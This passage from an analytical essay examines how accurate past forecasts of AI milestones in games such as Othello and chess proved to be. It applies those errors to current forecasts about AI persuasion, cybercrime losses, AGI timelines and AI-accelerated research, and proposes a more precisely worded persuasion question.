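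It doesn't fit Othello, where programs were already far stronger than any person and computer scientists knew the relevant search methods. Allis wrote in 1994 that the game might be solved in the coming decades only if somebody discovered an unknown structure in it. The 2002 list then predicted a solution in eight years. *Othello Is Finally Solved* announced in 2023 that perfect play leads to a draw, which gives the 2002 forecast a signed error of +13 years and a wait ratio of 2.6 (21/8). Allis's more pessimistic forecast was better, although the solution relied on computer search rather than a newly discovered structure.

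### Loose wording

Some apparent errors come from the wording of the question. In 1993 Whitley asked members of an online chess forum when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. One member asked whether this meant a single game or a match, and answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another answered 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match. A third thought that a program might win a game in 1996 but would never win a match, because no champion would agree to play one after losing a game to a machine.

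Kasparov lost his first tournament-condition game to Deep Blue in February 1996 and the match in May 1997. The first member was either exactly right or 23 years too late, depending on which loss a scorer counts. Both people who gave two dates expected the events to be at least ten years apart, but they were only 15 months apart.

The games on the 1990 list have similar problems. Renju is a Japanese game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The forecasters expected programs to play it above champion level in 2000, but Allis explained that this was a compromise between two versions of the game. He expected programs to solve the version without special opening rules but reach only grandmaster level at the professional version, so no single result could have matched the forecast for both.

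Loose wording probably affects forecasts about persuasion most. The date of a chess result can vary by nine years, depending on whether one accepts 1997 or 2006. Frey and Osborne's forecast came true by 2023 if it is about short written arguments, but is not due until 2033 if it is about highly social jobs. The difference between these two readings is larger than any difference between groups in the combined table.

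### Reviews of AI predictions in general

Reviews of AI forecasts cover many more predictions than exist for games, but most of those predictions concern human-level AI, so the reviews can't be used to compare one skill with another. Among the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala compared, gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Two predictions that far apart can't both be close to right, so many of them must be badly wrong whatever happens.

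They also tested a common suspicion that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lives, in time to benefit from it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against that explanation for the errors, but the review had too few outcomes to measure accuracy directly, since only 15 of the predictions had already failed and none could yet have succeeded.

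Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore held far fewer independent opinions than entries, and the same is true of the forecasts about games.

His own review was a short study, and he presented its findings as impressions. He also doubted that he would have done better at the time. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism of AI optimism would have persuaded him, but he couldn't be confident because he already knew how the predictions had turned out.

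## What the record implies for current forecasts

Forecasters are still predicting when AI will reach milestones in negotiation, persuasion, deception and strategic planning. The record from games suggests how much uncertainty to attach to each forecast, though it can't show which ones will come true.

### Forecasts still open

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) who answer new questions every month. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panelists forecast losses from online crime, and many expected AI-enabled deception to increase those losses. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI).

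The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios and regularly revises its forecasts. In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. A newer one, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks should happen, so its dates are not forecasts.

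Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a list of predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of other people's forecasts, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about AI doing a small business's taxes.

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | about January 2026 | a win rate at the game Slay the Spire 2 "comparable to a top player" | end of 2026 | about 20% |
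| Cotra | about January 2026 | organising a "typical-complexity wedding with 100 guests" | end of 2026 | about 20% |
| Cotra | about January 2026 | beating the leading expert in every field, including being "better at statecraft than Kissinger" | end of 2026 | 5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | "Superhuman Politicking" | November 2027 | none given |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
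| Patel | 2025 | doing taxes, including "emailing back and forth with anyone we need to hassle for invoices" | 2028 | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | FBI-reported losses from cyber-enabled crime of $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if it is rapid | 2031 | median forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | median, if it happens before 2100 |

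Cotra put the first two milestones on a list of five that AI probably would not reach, and expected to be right about four of them. This implies about a 20% chance that AI would reach each one.

Sam Altman's 2023 forecast that superhuman persuasion would come long before superhuman general intelligence is also open, though new evidence settles one reading of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than world-championship debaters did, even when the debaters prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. According to *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), the canvassers came from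 a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity.

If beating experts in text conversations is enough, AI had become a superhuman persuader by June 2026. If AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider quite likely, superhuman general intelligence will have followed superhuman persuasion by about a year and a half at most.

### Four forecasts and their precedents

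Four of the open forecasts cover strategy, negotiation, deception and a combination of many skills. They differ in whether anyone has measured a trend and whether a program can practise against a clear score.

| Forecast | Measured trend | Practice against a clear score | Depends on people's responses | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire 2 | none for a new game | possible, but the forecast excludes special training | no | Go with limited practice |
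| Wedding | none | only with simulated suppliers | yes | telephone banking |
| Losses from cybercrime | yes | no | yes | ratings trend in chess |
| AI better than top experts | for AI research only | for some research tasks | for some tasks | Simon and Newell's list |

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which players improve their deck as they fight up a tower. A specialised program could play it millions of times and learn from its win rate, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Such a program would not count towards Cotra's forecast, which concerns a general-purpose AI that has not trained on the game or read guides to it, and gets only "some time to learn" it. The 2016 survey's milestone of Go with limited practice had a similar restriction. The comparison with Go is imperfect, because AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, while a language model has read about many similar games.

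The wedding requires an AI to find a venue within the budget and go back and forth with caterers, photographers and other suppliers. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would manage a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the same date, so her forecast depended heavily on the size of the event and the number of people to deal with. An AI could practise with simulated suppliers but, as in Diplomacy, habits learned that way might not suit real people. Telephone banking is the closest precedent, because it also involves unpredictable people and laboratories have little reason to publish a comparison for either task. A wedding is easier to judge, because it leaves a record of prices, bookings and missed deadlines. But one easy wedding might satisfy the wording of the forecast, and Cotra planned to rely on the judgement of well-informed friends where a test was impractical.

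For cybercrime, the panel could start from a measured trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they keep doubling at that rate, the figure for 2031 will be:

predicted losses = 21 × (21 / 10.3)² ≈ $87 billion

Even for rapid AI progress, the panel's median is $70 billion, well below the extrapolated $87 billion, although the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Extending measured trends worked well in chess, which is a reason to take the $87 billion seriously. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and banks and potential victims adapt to new kinds of fraud. The FBI's total also leaves out unreported crimes and includes crimes unrelated to AI, so it could reach $87 billion even if AI became no better at deceiving people.

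The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is the most ambitious of the four. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI causing such a speedup by November. They also extrapolated several other measures, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Most of these extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

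None of those measures concerns negotiation or statecraft. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI that can do research will speed up the development of AI that can do everything else. Simon and Newell, and later Kokotajlo, wrongly expected success at a game to come with other abilities. However, chess programs could only play chess, while an AI that does research could work on its successor's social skills. It would still have to find out how real people respond, and more computing power would only partly speed that up.

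The wording also allows some dispute. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as AI "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the November forecast uses "better than". An AI that negotiates poorly could still meet either definition, since "virtually all" permits exceptions. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments slow it, missing the milestone by 2028 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

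The forecasters have changed their own dates a lot. Eli Lifland's median for this kind of AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then moved earlier in 2026. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo put the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 at 23% in August. By November, everyone on the team put it at 35% or higher.

### Applying past errors to a current median

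Past errors give another way to judge how uncertain a forecast date is. The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is a good example because the experts also gave a range. Their definition of AGI covers the work of salespeople, managers and diplomats as well as programmers, so it includes many social and strategic skills.

The survey took place in 2026, which makes the expected wait 24 years. Multiplying it by a wait ratio from the combined record of 26 forecasts shows when AGI would arrive if the panel's error were as large as that forecast's:

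corrected date = 2026 + 24 × wait ratio

| Position in the record | Wait ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth lowest of 26 | 0.20 | 2031 |
| Lower quartile | 0.27 | 2032 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 2044 |
| No error | 1.0 | 2050 |
| Upper quartile | 1.7 | 2067 |
| Fourth highest of 26 | 3.5 | 2110 |

Applying the middle half of past errors to this forecast gives a range of 2032 to 2067, compared with the experts' own middle 50% range of 2039 to 2065. Their late dates match the record quite well, but they seem to have allowed too little for an early arrival. They gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 54% of the way to their median date. In the record, 11 of the 26 milestones (42%) had arrived by the same fraction of the way to their median dates.

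It would be a mistake to conclude that the panel should simply change its forecast to 2044. Five of those 11 early arrivals were AlphaGo's victory, counted once for each person who had expected it later. Even if all 26 forecasts were independent, the margin of error for the average wait ratio would run from about 0.5 to 1.15:

standard deviation of the logarithms of the ratios ≈ 1.04

margin of error = e^(2.06 × 1.04 / √26) ≈ a factor of 1.5 either way

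This range includes 1, which would mean no correction. The average also depends heavily on which forecasts and disputed verdicts one accepts. The spread depends much less on these choices, because forecasts of every kind of skill missed in both directions, typically by a factor of two or three. The record is therefore a much better reason to widen the range of a current forecast than to move its middle.

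The range is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, the 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. Including that chance moves the median to about 2057. Second, most of the 26 past forecasts came from individuals, while the panel's date is the median of many answers. Such a median usually avoids the most extreme errors, as it did in the Edmonton chess survey. But a few of the high ratios belong to milestones that programs have still not reached, so the upper end of the range will keep rising.

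The same method gives a much narrower range for a short forecast. Patel's median was about three years away, and applying the middle half of past errors to it gives a range of about 2026 to 2030.

### Do errors about game programs apply to language models?

There is a good case that none of this carries over to general-purpose AI. Deep Blue could not play Go, and each new game needed a new program and a laboratory willing to build it. Language models acquire many skills from the same training, so they can reach a milestone that no one was aiming for. In the persuasion experiments, ordinary models from four companies were persuasive enough to compete with experts. AI also now helps to develop its successors, which no chess program did. If this feedback is strong, forecasts based on how long milestones took in games could be far too late.

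Recent surprises support part of this argument. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The 60% forecast therefore has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how long before 2040 the solution came.

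The panel was also too cautious about a trend that METR had already measured. In April and May, experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

But forecasts about language models have been too early as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with actual progress and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If a skill improves steadily at that pace, it takes longer to reach any given level:

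wait ratio = 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5

They later raised the figure to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, which implies wait ratios of 1.1 to 1.4. These errors are smaller than most in the game forecasts, but the forecasts had been tested for only a short time.

The grading provides almost no evidence about social skills, because none of its 15 individual predictions measured persuasion or negotiation. Seven concerned computing power. Second Thoughts also objected that the 65% mainly reflected quantities such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's effect on the speed of software research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of practical usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction. Both points are fair, and they show that the overall grade depends heavily on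 which quantities it includes.

Taylor reviewed predictions about 2025 and likewise found that most had overestimated AI, but noted that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. One forecaster Taylor quotes gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That prediction was about a year too early, whereas the panel's forecast for the same kind of achievement ran to 2040.

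Past wait ratios measure how badly people predict machines, and it isn't clear that people have become much better at this since they went from forecasting game programs to forecasting language models. Forecasters still disagree by decades about the same milestones. In an interview that Clark reports, Cotra thought AI that could sustain itself without human labour might arrive within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median was 50 years. This disagreement supports keeping the wide range. But the games record contains nothing like AI that speeds up AI research, so it can't show how likely the early end of that range is. If METR's estimate of the current speed-up is roughly right, it is reasonable to give early dates more weight than the record alone would justify, at least for skills that AI can practise without waiting for people.

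### Repairing a question about persuasion

Forecasters could learn more from their errors if the questions were more specific. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". That forecast describes no social skill, and "most disciplines" is open to interpretation. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out a more precise definition and gave it a probability of about 6%.

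A precisely worded question can still measure the wrong thing. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion". Eleven forecasters gave a median of 52%. In February 2025, ten people gave 41% on a second Metaculus question with the same wording (2025).

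The question had a deadline, a named source and a clear threshold. But OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category two months after the second forecast. A model could then have become extraordinarily persuasive without OpenAI reporting the score, so the forecasters were predicting what OpenAI would report as well as what AI would be able to do.

A better question would be "Will an experiment published by 31 December 2029 find that an AI system changes people's views more than professional persuaders do?" It would need several conditions to avoid repeating past disputes.

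| Condition | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| Researchers outside AI companies choose the professionals and measure the results | OpenAI could drop its own category |
| People talk by voice and know that they may be speaking to an AI | Cicero's opponents in the blitz league did not know |
| They rate their views again after a month | much of the effect of a conversation can fade |
| Each side has at least 1,000 conversations, and the AI leads by at least three points out of 100 | six games could not show whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov |
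| The date of publication counts | DeepMind kept AlphaStar's first wins secret past the end of the year |
| If nobody runs the experiment, the question is void | nobody seriously tried to reach some milestones in the 2016 survey |

The threshold of three points should be large enough to rule out luck. Suppose that people's changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be:

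margin = 1.96 × 20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.8 points

The true margin would be somewhat wider, because each professional would hold many of the conversations and their skill would vary. The experiment should therefore include at least 30 professionals, so that a few weak ones can't decide the result.

Adding conditions to a question also creates more ways for a forecaster to be right about AI but lose on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that users of prediction markets have coined a rude word for people who lose bets this way. For example, an AI might beat every professional in text but lead by only two points in speech. Separate questions about text and speech would be better than one question covering both.

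Forecasters should also estimate the chance that somebody will run the experiment. Otherwise, if nobody does and the question is voided, their forecasts won't show whether they foresaw the lack of interest.
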